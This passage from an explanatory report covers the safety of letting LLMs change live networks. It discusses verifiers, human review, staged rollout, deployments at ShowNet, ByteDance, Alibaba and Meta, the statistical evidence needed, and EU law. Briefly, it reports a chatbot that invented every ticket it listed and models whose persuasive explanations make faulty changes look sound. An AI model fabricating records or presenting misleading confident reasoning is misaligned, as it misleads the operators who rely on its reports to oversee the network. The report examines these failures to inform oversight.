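In AutoCedar, the wording of the feedback affected how many tasks the model completed. It completed 94 of 100 with the verifier's original messages, and all 100 when the feedback also specified whether to make the policy stricter or more permissive. However, the feedback loop ends when the tests pass, so a high pass rate shows that the model can satisfy the checker but doesn't show that the tests are complete.

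ReGeNet's reviewing agent helped much less. It rejected about 20% of first attempts, and only about a third of those then improved. Zilberman and colleagues examined 32 cases where the review lowered the score. In 31% of them, the reviewer found a real problem but suggested the wrong fix, and in 16% it objected to something correct. Another 25% came from inconsistent grading by the LLM that scored the results. Nobody loaded the configurations onto a device, so the scores show only how correct that LLM rated them.

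An LLM checker can still be useful. In *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration*, Sarıdaş, Salan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B both to write and to check settings for 5G base stations. They judged the results by starting each base station in an emulator. Checking raised the average success rate by 8.2% when the model wrote each settings file in one piece. The best version wrote and checked the file in segments, replaced only the faulty segments, and succeeded 94.4% of the time.

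LLMs can also check things that Batfish can't, such as whether a change matches a drawing of the network. Zilberman and colleagues therefore suggest using an LLM to interpret the request and a formal tool to check the configuration.

### An access list that passes every test

Suppose an operator asks a model to rewrite the guest access list so that guests can also use the office printers, whose addresses begin with 10.50.9. The operator states two requirements: guests must be able to reach the printers, and they must still be able to reach the internet. The model writes:

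```
ip access-list extended GUEST-IN
 permit ip 10.20.0.0 0.0.255.255 10.50.8.0 0.0.1.255
 deny ip 10.20.0.0 0.0.255.255 10.0.0.0 0.255.255.255
 permit ip any any
```

The wildcard mask "0.0.1.255" makes the first rule cover every address from 10.50.8.0 to 10.50.9.255, which includes payroll (10.50.8.0/24) as well as the printers. To cover only the printers, the rule should have used 10.50.9.0 with the mask "0.0.0.255".

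The commands are valid, so the syntax check passes. Batfish correctly proves that guests can reach the printers and the internet. In an emulator, test pages print and websites load. No test checks whether guests can reach payroll, because nobody stated that they must not. If the operator adds that requirement, Batfish can immediately return a counterexample, such as a packet from 10.20.0.5 to 10.50.8.20.

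A verifier compares a configuration with a requirement, so it can't detect that the requirement itself is wrong or missing. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a music app where band members may download any track of an album. A model could record this as a role called "band member", but then a member of any band could download the album. Later checks would miss the error because they would use the same definition.

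AutoCedar turns written requirements into small formal statements, has a person or an LLM approve each one, and then verifies the policy against them. In a test with 200 sets of requirements, it produced a verified policy for 197, but 19 of these did not match an independently prepared reference policy. The other 178 did, compared with 132 when the same model was asked to write the policy directly.

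The risk is greatest when one model writes both the requirement and the configuration. If the model has an outdated address for payroll, both will protect the wrong machines, and the verifier will report success because they agree. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, found that models' translations into formal requirements usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, and warns that verification based on them can give false assurance. In Clarify, by Mondal and colleagues, the operator's check reduces this risk, and the check is manageable because each requirement covers a single new rule.

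Comparing the network before and after the change can reveal requirements that nobody thought to state. In the printer example, the old access list blocked payroll, so Batfish would list guest traffic to payroll as newly allowed. Someone would still have to recognise this as a mistake, because the same list would include the intended access to the printers. The comparison wouldn't help on a new network, or if the old access list already exposed payroll.

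### Human review

A person may know that guests must never reach payroll even if the rule isn't written down. Many companies already have a process for using such knowledge. According to Auge and colleagues, a change advisory board typically approves the purpose, expected impact and test plan before anyone prepares a change, then examines the test results before deployment. The first review is a good time to add a missing requirement, because the board can still influence what the tests check.

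The draft framework by Cui and colleagues describes how people could review changes proposed by an LLM. The reviewer checks that the change serves its purpose, follows company policy and the law, and creates no security problem. The system records the decision, the evidence the model used and the command that was finally run. Each change also receives a risk level, based on factors such as how much of the network it affects and how often operators have had to undo past changes. For high-impact changes, a person must make the final decision.

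The document is an Internet-Draft from July 2026 that expires on January 2, 2027. It is not a standard, so nobody is obliged to follow it. Parts of it are unfinished. The text allows a reviewer to postpone a decision and requires the record to include the risk level, but the proposed data format has no place for either.

One weakness of human review is that engineers can easily stop reading closely when they have many changes to check and few are faulty. If automatic checks leave one faulty change in every 200 and an engineer reviews 40 changes a day, the engineer would see a faulty one about once every five working days. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of software developers said they always check AI-written code before release. Many also said it takes more effort to review than code written by people. Network engineers may be more careful, but they would face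 the same pressure as the number of proposed changes grows.

A wrong proposal can also come with a convincing explanation. The draft asks the model to give its reasons and predict what would happen without the change. These answers can help a reviewer find a false assumption, but they can also make a bad change look well founded. SADE, for example, raised false alarms on healthy networks but still had the best reasoning scores on them. Cui and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, as an open problem. They also say a confidence score is not enough on its own.

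Clearer presentation could make review easier. AutoCedar shows the reviewer one requirement at a time, in plain English, next to the sentence it came from. An operator could present the differences that Batfish finds in the same way, so that the reviewer reads "guests can now reach payroll" instead of looking for an error in the wildcard mask "0.0.1.255".

Operators could also reserve careful review for the riskiest changes. Zilberman and colleagues suggest sending a change to a person if it fails its first automatic review, since changes that passed that review scored higher on average. However, a harmful change would then receive little attention if it had a low risk rating or if the automatic reviewer wrongly accepted it. The printer change might well be rated low risk because it affects only one access list.

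### Staged rollout and rollback

The order in which an operator changes several routers matters, as does the order of commands on one router. Suppose router A sends its payroll traffic through router B, and the operator wants to reverse this so that B sends its payroll traffic through A. If the operator changes B first, B sends payroll traffic to A while A still sends it to B, and the packets loop between them until the operator changes A. Changing A first avoids the loop.

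Batfish would find no loop in either the old or the new configuration. To detect a loop that occurs during the change, the operator has to verify the intermediate configurations. There are nine of these when ten devices are changed one at a time in a fixed order. Even these checks do not cover the short periods after each step when the routers exchange new routes. Bilal and colleagues consider installing a change without such temporary failures a greater challenge than finding the new configuration.

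In a staged rollout, the operator changes a few devices first, compares measurements such as packet loss with their earlier values, and continues only if they stay within set limits. This can expose problems that the earlier checks could not, such as a hardware fault or an overloaded link. Because the devices are live, a staged rollout limits the damage from an error instead of preventing it.

If the measurements get worse, the operator restores the old configuration. This has to work even if the change has cut the connection to the device, as happened in the 2021 Meta outage. NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, handles this with a confirmed commit. The device applies the change but restores its old configuration unless it receives a confirmation within a set time. Zilberman and colleagues note that ReGeNet writes plain command-line text, which has no such protection,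 and that operators would need to add it.

A staged rollout would probably not reveal the error in the printer example. Guests could print and browse, payroll would work normally, and no measurement would get worse. The operator might learn of the mistake only after a guest had copied salary records, and restoring the old access list would not undo the leak.

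## What has happened when network engineers used these systems in practice?

Most of the results so far come from emulated networks and from tasks that researchers wrote. Working engineers ask about whatever has gone wrong that day, and they have colleagues and other tools to fall back on. Accounts from a Tokyo trade show and from ByteDance, Alibaba and Meta describe what happened when engineers used LLMs on real networks.

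### Two weeks at a trade show

The Tokyo chatbot described earlier ran on ShowNet, a temporary network that engineers build each year for the Interop Tokyo exhibition. In 2025 ShowNet had about 700 devices in 21 racks, with routers and switches from eight vendors, and it connected exhibitors and visitors to the internet. Nakamura and Eguchi offered the chatbot to the engineers from May 31 to June 13, which covered the show and most of the construction. Of the 828 engineers on the project, 105 used it: 27 experts who designed and ran the network, 41 junior engineers, and 37 specialists whom vendors had sent to support their products.

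The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1. It could search documents, read tickets and run commands on live devices, but it could not change the devices, so it had only the two lowest of the four degrees of authority.

Engineers could mark any response as helpful or faulty. They rated 389 responses, and 265 of the ratings (68.1%) were positive.

| Task | Ratings | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the status of devices | 61 | 77.0% |
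| Explaining technologies and commands | 84 | 70.2% |
| Analysing configurations | 161 | 68.9% |
| Troubleshooting | 46 | 58.7% |
| Managing the project | 32 | 50.0% |
| Other | 5 | 100% |

Checking status often takes one command per device, and the model then only has to summarise the output. Troubleshooting takes several steps because the model has to generate possible causes and rule them out. The lower rating for troubleshooting fits the benchmark results, but there were so few ratings that the 18-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

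The ratings also varied with the tools that the chatbot used in a conversation:

| Tools used | Ratings | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and live commands | 67 | 79.1% |
| Live commands | 109 | 73.4% |
| Documents | 127 | 61.4% |
| Tickets | 23 | 60.9% |
| All three | 5 | 60.0% |
| Documents and tickets | 18 | 50.0% |
| Live commands and tickets | 9 | 44.4% |
| None | 31 | 77.4% |

The last row is the totals minus the other rows. Conversations without any tool did almost as well as the best combination, so the table can't show how much each tool helped. Engineers probably asked harder questions when they needed the network's own data. Ticket conversations did poorly partly because the chatbot could only list and display tickets, so it could do little with them except summarise. In one case, the chatbot invented every ticket it listed.

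The chatbot's 14.9% syntax error rate could be higher on less familiar equipment, because the devices it could reach came from four companies whose manuals are probably in the model's training data. When engineers asked about devices without public manuals, the chatbot often wrote incorrect configurations.

The experts and the junior engineers gave similar shares of positive ratings, 71.2% and 69.8%, but only 43.8% of the ratings from the vendors' specialists were positive. Nakamura and Eguchi attribute this to training. They had explained the chatbot to the other two groups in person, while the specialists received only slides and tended to ask for things it couldn't do. The specialists may also have rated it lower because they know their own products well enough to notice errors a student would miss. Their 32 ratings are too few to show which explanation is right.

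Junior engineers used the chatbot mainly as a tutor. The longest exchange on one topic ran for 42 rounds of questions and answers, as a junior engineer setting up a new Cisco switch asked about each command, including those for remote login and access lists. The chatbot could not change a device itself, but engineers could type in whatever it suggested.

The 68.1% figure has serious limits. Engineers rated only 9.7% of the 4,007 responses, and they chose which ones. The true share of helpful responses could therefore be anywhere from 7%, if every unrated response was bad, to 97%, if every one was good. It is presumably well inside that range, but the ratings alone can't narrow it. Engineers also rated responses on what they believed at the time, so a convincing wrong answer could have earned a positive rating. Nakamura and Eguchi note that coding and tool-use benchmarks also report scores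 of around 70%, but those scores count tasks that pass a test rather than engineers' opinions, so the agreement means little. The study also didn't compare engineers who had the chatbot with engineers who didn't.

### NetAssistant at ByteDance

ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, uses its model for a much narrower task. When an application misbehaves, its developers often ask the network engineer on call whether the network is the cause. In *NetAssistant*, Wang, Abhashkumar and colleagues (2024) studied 7,189 such requests and found that 43% were general questions about the network's health, such as "Is there any problem with the network in Santa Clara?" They built a chatbot to answer these questions, and it has run since April 2020, at first without an LLM.

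The LLM's only task is to work out what the user wants. Ordinary software first finds the names in the question and converts them to official ones, so "Santa Clara" becomes a particular data centre. A similarity search then narrows more than 100 types of question to about ten, and an LLM with 13 billion parameters chooses from those. If a name is missing or ambiguous, the chatbot asks for it. If no type fits, it shows the manual.

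The chatbot then follows a workflow that network engineers have drawn as a flowchart. One workflow might check whether a switch responds, then read its error logs, then look at its traffic. Wang and colleagues tried using LLMs for the diagnosis itself but found that the models of the time had trouble with diagnostic logic and live monitoring data.

This design greatly limits the harm a misreading can do but doesn't eliminate it, because a workflow can include an action, such as pausing a service on a switch to see whether the service is causing an overload. The LLM can only trigger actions that an engineer has prepared, and the software restricts some workflows to particular staff.

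In July and August 2023, 476 people used the NetAssistant chatbot, usually 100 to 200 times a day in total. Wang and colleagues estimate that it prevented 50–90% of daily requests to on-call engineers. They counted a request as prevented if someone used the chatbot and then didn't contact an engineer, so the figure includes people who gave up or whose problem went away. Requests that reached an engineer with the chatbot's diagnosis took about 20–25% less time in most cases. The comparison was not randomised, and the problems people took to the chatbot first may have been easier.

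Wang and colleagues also checked the diagnoses from March to August 2023. Each month, between 8.5% and 12.3% of the chatbot's reports of a network fault were wrong, mostly because of noisy monitoring data. It missed at most 1.25% of the incidents that users noticed. These rates can't be compared directly with the 17% in FaulT-Bench, because that figure is the share of healthy networks in which agents reported a fault. Wang and colleagues' rates also cover the whole system, so they give almost no information about how often the LLM misread a question.

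Two incidents show how such a system can mislead people even when the LLM interprets the question correctly. In one, a routine check missed a dead switch because it tested only the management port, which was still working. The alert arrived two hours late, and the engineers corrected the workflow afterwards. In the other, the chatbot repeated the network team's early suspicion that a recent configuration change had caused a large failure. The engineers later traced the failure to an older mistake on a different device.

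Fixed workflows answer only the questions that someone anticipated. In a study with network professionals, *MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) found that real requests are too diverse to list in advance. ByteDance can accept this limit because many of its users ask the same few questions, and a person handles the rest.

### BiAn at Alibaba

Alibaba Cloud, which had 87 data centres in January 2025, uses LLMs to help diagnose network failures. When one device fails in a large network, its neighbours raise alarms too, and an operator has to work out which device is at fault. The average incident produces 26 megabytes of alerts, and finding the cause often takes more than ten minutes. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's system, BiAn, which reads the alerts and ranks the devices that may be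 at fault.

Existing monitoring software first selects six suspicious devices. The LLMs then work through fixed stages:

1. They summarise the alerts from 11 monitoring tools for each device.
2. They check each device for seven kinds of trouble, such as congestion or a connection that keeps dropping and returning.
3. They give each device a score for how likely it is to be the cause. The scores add up to 1.
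4. If the scores are too close to call, they score the likeliest devices again, this time with a map of the network and a timeline of events.

BiAn runs the last stage three times, because an LLM can give different answers to the same question, and averages each device's ranks rather than its scores. Suppose device A scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in the three runs, and device B scores 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. B has the higher average score, 0.47 against 0.43, because of one unusual run. BiAn still places A first, because A ranked first twice and second once.

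In an early version, the LLMs planned their own analysis, but they often repeated actions, failed to stop, or collected so much material that their results got worse. The agents in NetConfArena and NetAgentBench had similar problems. The team replaced this planning with the fixed stages, which are more reliable but less flexible.

Operators receive BiAn's ranking with an explanation, check it against the monitoring data and decide what to do. BiAn can't change the network itself. Wang and colleagues tested the ranking on 357 past incidents in which operators had already agreed on the faulty device, and compared it with an existing tool that identifies the device with the most alerts as the faulty one.

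| Faulty device is | BiAn | Existing tool |
|---|---|---|
| First in the ranking | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| In the top two | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| In the top three | 99.3% | 93.0% |

Operators handle about 202 incidents in a typical week. If the same error rates applied to all of them, BiAn's first choice would be wrong about 9 times a week, compared with about 28 for the existing tool. The choice of LLM made little difference. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and the Qwen model that Alibaba uses, all ranked the right device first in 93–96% of cases.

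BiAn was least accurate in the most serious incidents, where its first choice was right less than 90% of the time. Several things tend to go wrong at once in such incidents, and the extra alerts make the important ones harder to pick out. The system also assumes that a single device is at fault, doesn't yet handle faults in the links between devices, and can't find a failure that produced no alerts.

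Alibaba had one operator investigate each incident with BiAn while the operator on call investigated it in the usual way. Operators using BiAn found the cause 20.5% faster on average and 55.2% faster in high-risk incidents. This is better evidence than ByteDance's comparison because both people worked on the same incident. But the operator on call also had to manage a live emergency, which may account for part of the difference.

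Wang and colleagues also replayed an incident from before BiAn existed. BiAn identified the faulty router in 28 seconds. The operators had taken 22 minutes, but that included confirming the fault and isolating the router.

Asking BiAn to explain its ranking made its scores more decisive without making it more accurate. A leading device might score 0.7 instead of 0.5, for example, but an operator would be wrong to treat the higher score as stronger evidence.

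According to Wang and colleagues, acting on the wrong device is usually tolerable at Alibaba. That is presumably because its data centres have spare equipment to carry the traffic. A company with one router at each office would have no such backup.

### Confucius at Meta

Meta's system covers the widest range of work, but the least is known about its results. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, a framework for building network-management applications in which several LLM agents work together. Confucius represents each job as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps connected by arrows that show which steps must finish before others can begin and never form a loop. For the guest Wi-Fi request, looking up the payroll addresses and reading the current access list could happen at the same time. Both would have to finish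 before an agent wrote the new rule, and a verifier would then check it.

Confucius connects to Meta's existing validation software, which checks critical operations. Much of the design's safety depends on that software, and in 2021 a bug in an audit tool let the disastrous command through.

By August 2025, Confucius had been in operation for two years and supported more than 60 applications, which shows that Meta's engineers found it useful enough to keep building on. These figures don't measure its accuracy, and the paper's abstract gives no error rate or comparison with engineers working without it. The abstract also doesn't separate applications that only read data from any that change the network.

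| System | What the LLM does | What software and people do | Main result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShowNet chatbot | Answers questions, writes commands that read data | Software runs the commands, engineers make any changes | 68.1% of rated responses positive | Nothing |
| NetAssistant | Identifies the type of question | Engineers' workflows make the diagnosis | About 10% of reported faults wrong | Nothing |
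| BiAn | Ranks suspicious devices | Monitoring software picks the suspects, operators decide | First choice right in 95.5% of incidents | 86.3% for an existing tool |
| Confucius | Plans and carries out steps in many applications | Existing software validates critical operations | Over 60 applications | Nothing |

Companies in other fields also tightly limit what their agents do without human involvement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems and 20 detailed case studies, across 26 fields. Of the agents in use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to judge their work. Developers named reliability as their biggest problem. Models have improved a lot since then, so the limits may now be looser.

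### Telecoms operators

ByteDance, Alibaba and Meta run networks for their own services, while telecoms operators sell connections to the public. Telecoms operators usually describe their progress towards automation with a scale from TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers. The scale runs from level 0, where people do everything by hand, to level 5, where the network runs itself.

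Operators' networks are typically at level 2 or 3, according to IETF's *Network Management Agent Concept* (2026), a July working draft, not a standard. At these levels, automation mostly follows preset policies and reacts to problems after they occur. Level 4 requires software that keeps checking whether the network meets its goals and corrects the network when it doesn't.

The scale measures how automated a network is, not what an LLM is allowed to do, so a high level doesn't show that an operator trusts an LLM. Alibaba's software already makes most repairs unattended. In a typical week, it uses preset rules to repair 2,377 anomalies, about 92% of the total, without a person or an LLM. If an LLM chose the repair itself, however, nobody could have tested that repair in advance.

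The argument for taking this step is that rules can't cover every situation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI based Network Management Agent(NMA)*, the February version of the same draft, argue that level 4 requires planning and attention to context that rule-based controllers can't provide. Cui and colleagues likewise point out that traditional automation often fails in situations its designers didn't expect. But operators also have the fewest past cases of those situations to test a model on.

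Four of the February draft's six authors work for companies that sell network equipment (Huawei, Cisco and ZTE), which matters when weighing its arguments. The other two work for China Mobile, an operator, and CAICT, a Chinese research institute.

Claims about savings come mainly from vendors. A paper on the website of the equipment maker Nokia reports that agents cut operating costs by 30–50% in vendors' early trials. A trial may cover only the tasks that suit an agent best, and a savings figure leaves out the cost of rare but serious mistakes, such as a long outage that could cancel years of savings.

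According to the same paper, operators hesitate mainly because an agent could make a wrong decision and cause an outage. Another concern is "agent sprawl", in which a company ends up with hundreds of separate agents that nobody oversees as a whole. Two agents could then undo each other's work, for example if one moved traffic off a link to save power and the other moved it back to reduce delay. Engineers' jobs would also change, from operating the network themselves to directing agents.

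These are customers' worries as a vendor describes them. The GSMA, as described earlier, warned that general models perform poorly in telecoms and also warned about dependence on outside suppliers.

The operators were also cautious in the projects described earlier. No evaluation of Swisscom and Cisco's Aether, AT&T's OTel or Orange's system for 5G orders tested an LLM making unattended changes to a live public network.

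### Has a model caused an outage?

As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented public case of an LLM's change to a network causing an outage or nearly causing one. The published mistakes are smaller, such as ShowNet's invented tickets and BiAn's wrong first choices, and the people using these systems could catch them.

These deployments are weak evidence that LLMs are safe to put in charge of networks, mainly because few of the systems could have caused an outage. ShowNet's chatbot could not change a device, BiAn only advises, and NetAssistant can trigger only what engineers have prepared. Bilal and colleagues' survey likewise found few operational systems that execute changes.

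An LLM could also have been involved in an outage without anyone outside the company finding out. If the junior engineer at ShowNet had copied a faulty access list from the chatbot and cut off an exhibition hall, the switch's log would have shown only the engineer's name. Companies rarely publish the details that would reveal an LLM's part in a failure. Facebook never identified the command behind its 2021 outage, even though the outage affected users worldwide.

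Incident reports would miss some of the harm caused by LLMs. A wrong diagnosis can send engineers to a healthy router while the real fault continues, and the report would then list the original fault as the cause. An access list that lets guests reach payroll systems causes no outage, so it may never appear in a report.

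## How much evidence would justify letting a model change a live network?

Past deployments provide little evidence about how safe it would be to let a model run a network. An operator needs to know how often a model's changes would go wrong, and how much harm a wrong change would do, before giving the model more authority.

### From error rates to downtime

Operators often measure reliability as availability, the share of time that a service works. A common target for telecoms networks is 99.999%, which allows about 5.3 minutes of downtime a year. The Meta outage of 2021 lasted about six hours, as much downtime as the target allows in about 68 years.

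Suppose an LLM makes 1,000 changes a day on a large network. If 1% of them are wrong and the checks catch 95% of the wrong ones, the number of bad changes that reach the network each day is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5

That is one bad change every two days, or about 183 a year. If each one took down the whole network, engineers would have to restore service in under two seconds every time to meet the target.

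Most bad changes affect far less than the whole network, so severity matters as well as frequency. Consider two systems at a company with 1,000 offices:

| System | Bad changes a year | Effect of each | Total downtime a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 183 | One office offline for 10 minutes | 1,830 office-minutes |
| B | 1 | All 1,000 offices offline for six hours | 360,000 office-minutes |

System B makes far fewer errors but causes almost 200 times as much downtime. A single catch rate can hide this difference, because checks that examine one device at a time might catch 95% of all errors but miss most of those that spread across the network. Downtime also doesn't measure some kinds of harm, such as an access list that exposes payroll.

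### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a model completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

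The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This result, the rule of three, gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be much lower.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Bad changes at that rate, with 1,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 75 a day |
| 480 | 0.6% | 6 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
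| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 100 days |

The benchmark in the draft by Cui and colleagues has 40 tasks and NetConfArena has 480, so even a perfect score on either could not rule out a failure rate high enough to cause many bad changes. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the operator needs about 47,000 trials in total.

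An operator that makes 1,000 changes a day could collect 30,000 trials in a month. One that makes 20 a day would need more than four years to collect as many, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

For the most serious failures, trials alone can't provide enough evidence. Suppose a bad change takes down the whole network for ten minutes. The 99.999% target allows one such failure about every 1.9 years. At 1,000 changes a day, that is one in roughly 690,000 changes. Demonstrating that rate would take about 2.1 million trials without such a failure.

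A trial should count as clean only if the test would have detected a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a study found no harm. It recommends considering how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long. Similarly, the faulty access list in the earlier printer example passed every test, so that trial would have been wrongly counted as clean.

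### What breaks the inference

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but benchmark tasks often resemble one another. NetConfArena's 480 tasks are five versions each of 96 templates. If a model always solved either all five versions of a template or none, the benchmark would provide only 96 independent trials. A perfect score would then put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3.1% instead of 0.6%. The right figure for a real model is probably between the two.

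The trial results also apply only to the system tested. The failure rate may change if the provider updates the model or the operator changes the prompt or tools. An operator can reduce this problem by running a fixed version of a model on its own computers, or by repeating a set of tests after every update.

Results from a simple network may not hold on a complex one. In *SoK* (October 2026), a review that includes new experiments, Li, Li and colleagues tested Jev, a system that interprets requests and returns decisions. Jev solved 107 of 120 access-policy tasks with 4 interacting requirements, but only 47 of 120 with 64. An operator who tested it only on policies with few requirements would greatly overestimate its reliability on those with many.

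If a benchmark's answers are public, a model may have learned them in training. The draft by Cui and colleagues stores at least one correct configuration with every task and proposes sharing tasks in a common format. That makes systems easier to compare, but it also makes the answers more likely to end up in training data. An operator can avoid the problem by testing on its own recent changes, which no outside model should have seen.

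LLM judges add another source of error. If a judge misses a fifth of failures at random, the upper limit rises only from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. But if it always misses one type of error, such as a missing "deny" line, its clean verdicts provide no evidence about that error, however many there are. The draft's main score avoids this problem by testing how the emulated network behaves. The draft also scores the agent's reasoning, which can depend on a summary written by another LLM, but a run that passes all the tests counts as correct regardless of that score.

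The draft also proposes adding new solutions to the reference answers once they pass all the tests. If the tests are incomplete, a faulty configuration could become a reference answer.

### Is the decision fast enough?

A correct change can still arrive too late. If a link fails, traffic may be lost until the software has interpreted the situation, chosen a new route and installed it. Li and colleagues reviewed 139 families of papers about systems that make such decisions, with each family containing the reports on one piece of work. Fifty families included a claim that the system was fast enough for a control loop (a repeated cycle of measuring, deciding and acting) or for some other time budget. Only four of those supported the claim with measurements that matched the budget and covered the same part of the process.

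Only nine families reported how long the slowest 5% of decisions took, and four reported how often the system met its deadline. The papers on the other 46 systems did not provide the evidence to show they were fast enough, but that does not mean they were too slow. A sample of 98 papers from a wider search had similar rates of claims and support.

Studies often stop timing a network change before tests confirm that it worked. Li and colleagues changed routes in an emulated ring of eight routers. A half-second decision accounted for 91.9% of the time until the router software received the new configuration, but only 47.2% of the time until tests confirmed the new route. Timing only to the earlier point would have missed about half the wait.

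Another gap is the effect of queueing. In the same network, Li and colleagues delayed each decision by a fixed half second, without using a model. All 300 requests finished within a ten-second limit when they came one at a time, but none did when about five arrived each second.

Requests were delayed because the system handled one decision at a time. It finished two a second while five arrived, so the queue grew by about three requests a second. After one minute, around 180 requests were waiting, and a new one would wait about 90 seconds for its turn. Li and colleagues began measuring at that point, so every request they counted was already too late. The median time to a confirmed result was 234 seconds.

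At half a second per decision, the system would still have kept up on average if it had made three or more decisions at once. But delays can become serious even before a queue is overloaded. In a second experiment, which moved or scaled small services on two machines, each decision took a tenth of a second and requests kept the system busy 95% of the time. Only 18.6% of requests finished within two seconds, compared with 76.0% when they came one at a time.

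Both queueing tests used previously recorded execution times, so they do not show how simultaneous changes might slow one another down. Operators should test with the number of requests they expect during a major failure, when many alarms arrive together.

### Feasibility and coverage

Many systems have the model choose from a list of possible actions. Li and colleagues distinguish two checks on this choice. A **feasibility check** determines whether the network can carry out the chosen action alongside its other work. For example, two data transfers might each fit on a link but overload it together. A **coverage check** determines whether the list contains any acceptable action. If every route on the list crosses a failed link, the model can't choose a good one and should ask for another option or alert a person.

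The probability of a correct choice is therefore

P(the list contains an acceptable action) × P(the model chooses one, if the list contains one)

If the list is adequate 90% of the time and the model chooses correctly from an adequate list 99% of the time, the result is correct about 89% of the time. Improving the list could add almost ten percentage points, compared with at most one from improving the model.

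A model that detects a missing option in one task may not do so in another. When no suitable service description was available, Jev output a request for a new one in 45 of 48 cases. When no route could meet the requirements, it reported this in only 4 of 120 cases. An ordinary program handled all the routing cases correctly in under a millisecond, because the requirements were already in a form it could process. Li and colleagues recommend using the model to interpret the request and ordinary software to check feasibility.

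Li and colleagues also counted how many papers named a component responsible for each check. Their table lists such a component for feasibility in 68 of the 139 families and for coverage in 13. They warn that the counts "support no prevalence estimate", so the table doesn't show that over 90% of systems lack a coverage check. When two LLMs independently reread 129 of the families, both found a coverage check in 43 of them, while the published table listed one in only 11. The counts depend heavily on how the reader interprets a paper's description.

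### How often do people get it wrong?

Engineers make mistakes too, so an operator might accept an imperfect model if it did better than they do. For *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) surveyed data-centre operators on behalf of the Uptime Institute, a company that studies data-centre reliability. Of 220 respondents, 92% said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages of the past three years. The most common problem was that staff did not follow procedures. Of the 122 who answered another question, 41% named configuration or change management failures as a common cause of major network outages.

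These figures do not show how often people's changes fail. Suppose two operators each have ten outages a year, and bad changes cause four of them. If one operator makes 1,000 changes a year, 0.4% of its changes cause an outage. If the other makes 100,000, the rate is 0.004%, which is 100 times lower even though changes cause the same share of its outages. Reliable public figures for the share of human changes that go wrong seem to be lacking, so each operator would need to measure its own.

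"Human error" is also a broad category. Donnellan and colleagues point out that when a misconfigured update causes an outage, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was a software defect, a wrong change or failed testing. An outage caused by an LLM could also count as human error, because a person decided to deploy the model.

The fairest comparison is between changes prepared by the model and changes prepared by an engineer with the usual scripts and tools, with both sets going through the same checks and review. If only one side had safeguards such as a verifier or a colleague's review, the comparison would favor that side. The operator should assign requests at random, because otherwise the model may receive mostly easy ones. Reviewers should not know who prepared a change.

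Such a trial can be practical if it counts errors before the checks run. An operator then needs about 4,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 0.5%. If the checks catch 95% of the errors and the trial counts only those that get past them, the rates fall to 0.05% and 0.025%, and the operator needs about 94,000 changes in each group. However, counting errors before the checks can mislead if the model's errors are harder to catch than an engineer's.

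The trial should also include ordinary automation where it exists, because a script may be a better option for a routine change than either an engineer or an LLM. Only 48 of the 139 families that Li and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a method that did not use machine learning.

A model can be riskier than a team of engineers even if both make errors at the same rate. An engineer who misunderstands a command may misconfigure a few routers before a colleague notices, but a model that manages 1,000 routers could make the same mistake on all of them within minutes.

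### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. For critical digital infrastructure, these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July to postpone them until December 2, 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the delay was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Standards bodies had published one of them by then.

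Most LLM systems for network management will probably not count as high-risk even after that date. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft EU guidelines, explains that an infrastructure system falls into this category only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its provider intends it as a "safety component", which means that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.
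- It serves the management and operation of critical infrastructure.
- A government has designated the organisation that uses it as a "critical entity".

The European Commission's draft gives examples for digital infrastructure. It classes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not systems that handle trouble tickets, optimise the network, answer questions about maintenance guides or predict network load. An agent that reroutes traffic seems closest to network optimisation. Classification is less clear for an agent that supervises a safety system, because the draft also treats supervision of another system's safety function as a safety function.

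Systems already in use before December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or a public authority uses them. It is unclear whether replacing the LLM inside a system would count as a significant change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

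Operators can't use this part of the Act to decide how much evidence they need, because its test for infrastructure concerns physical harm, which a long outage or a leak of salary records may not cause.

### Widening authority step by step

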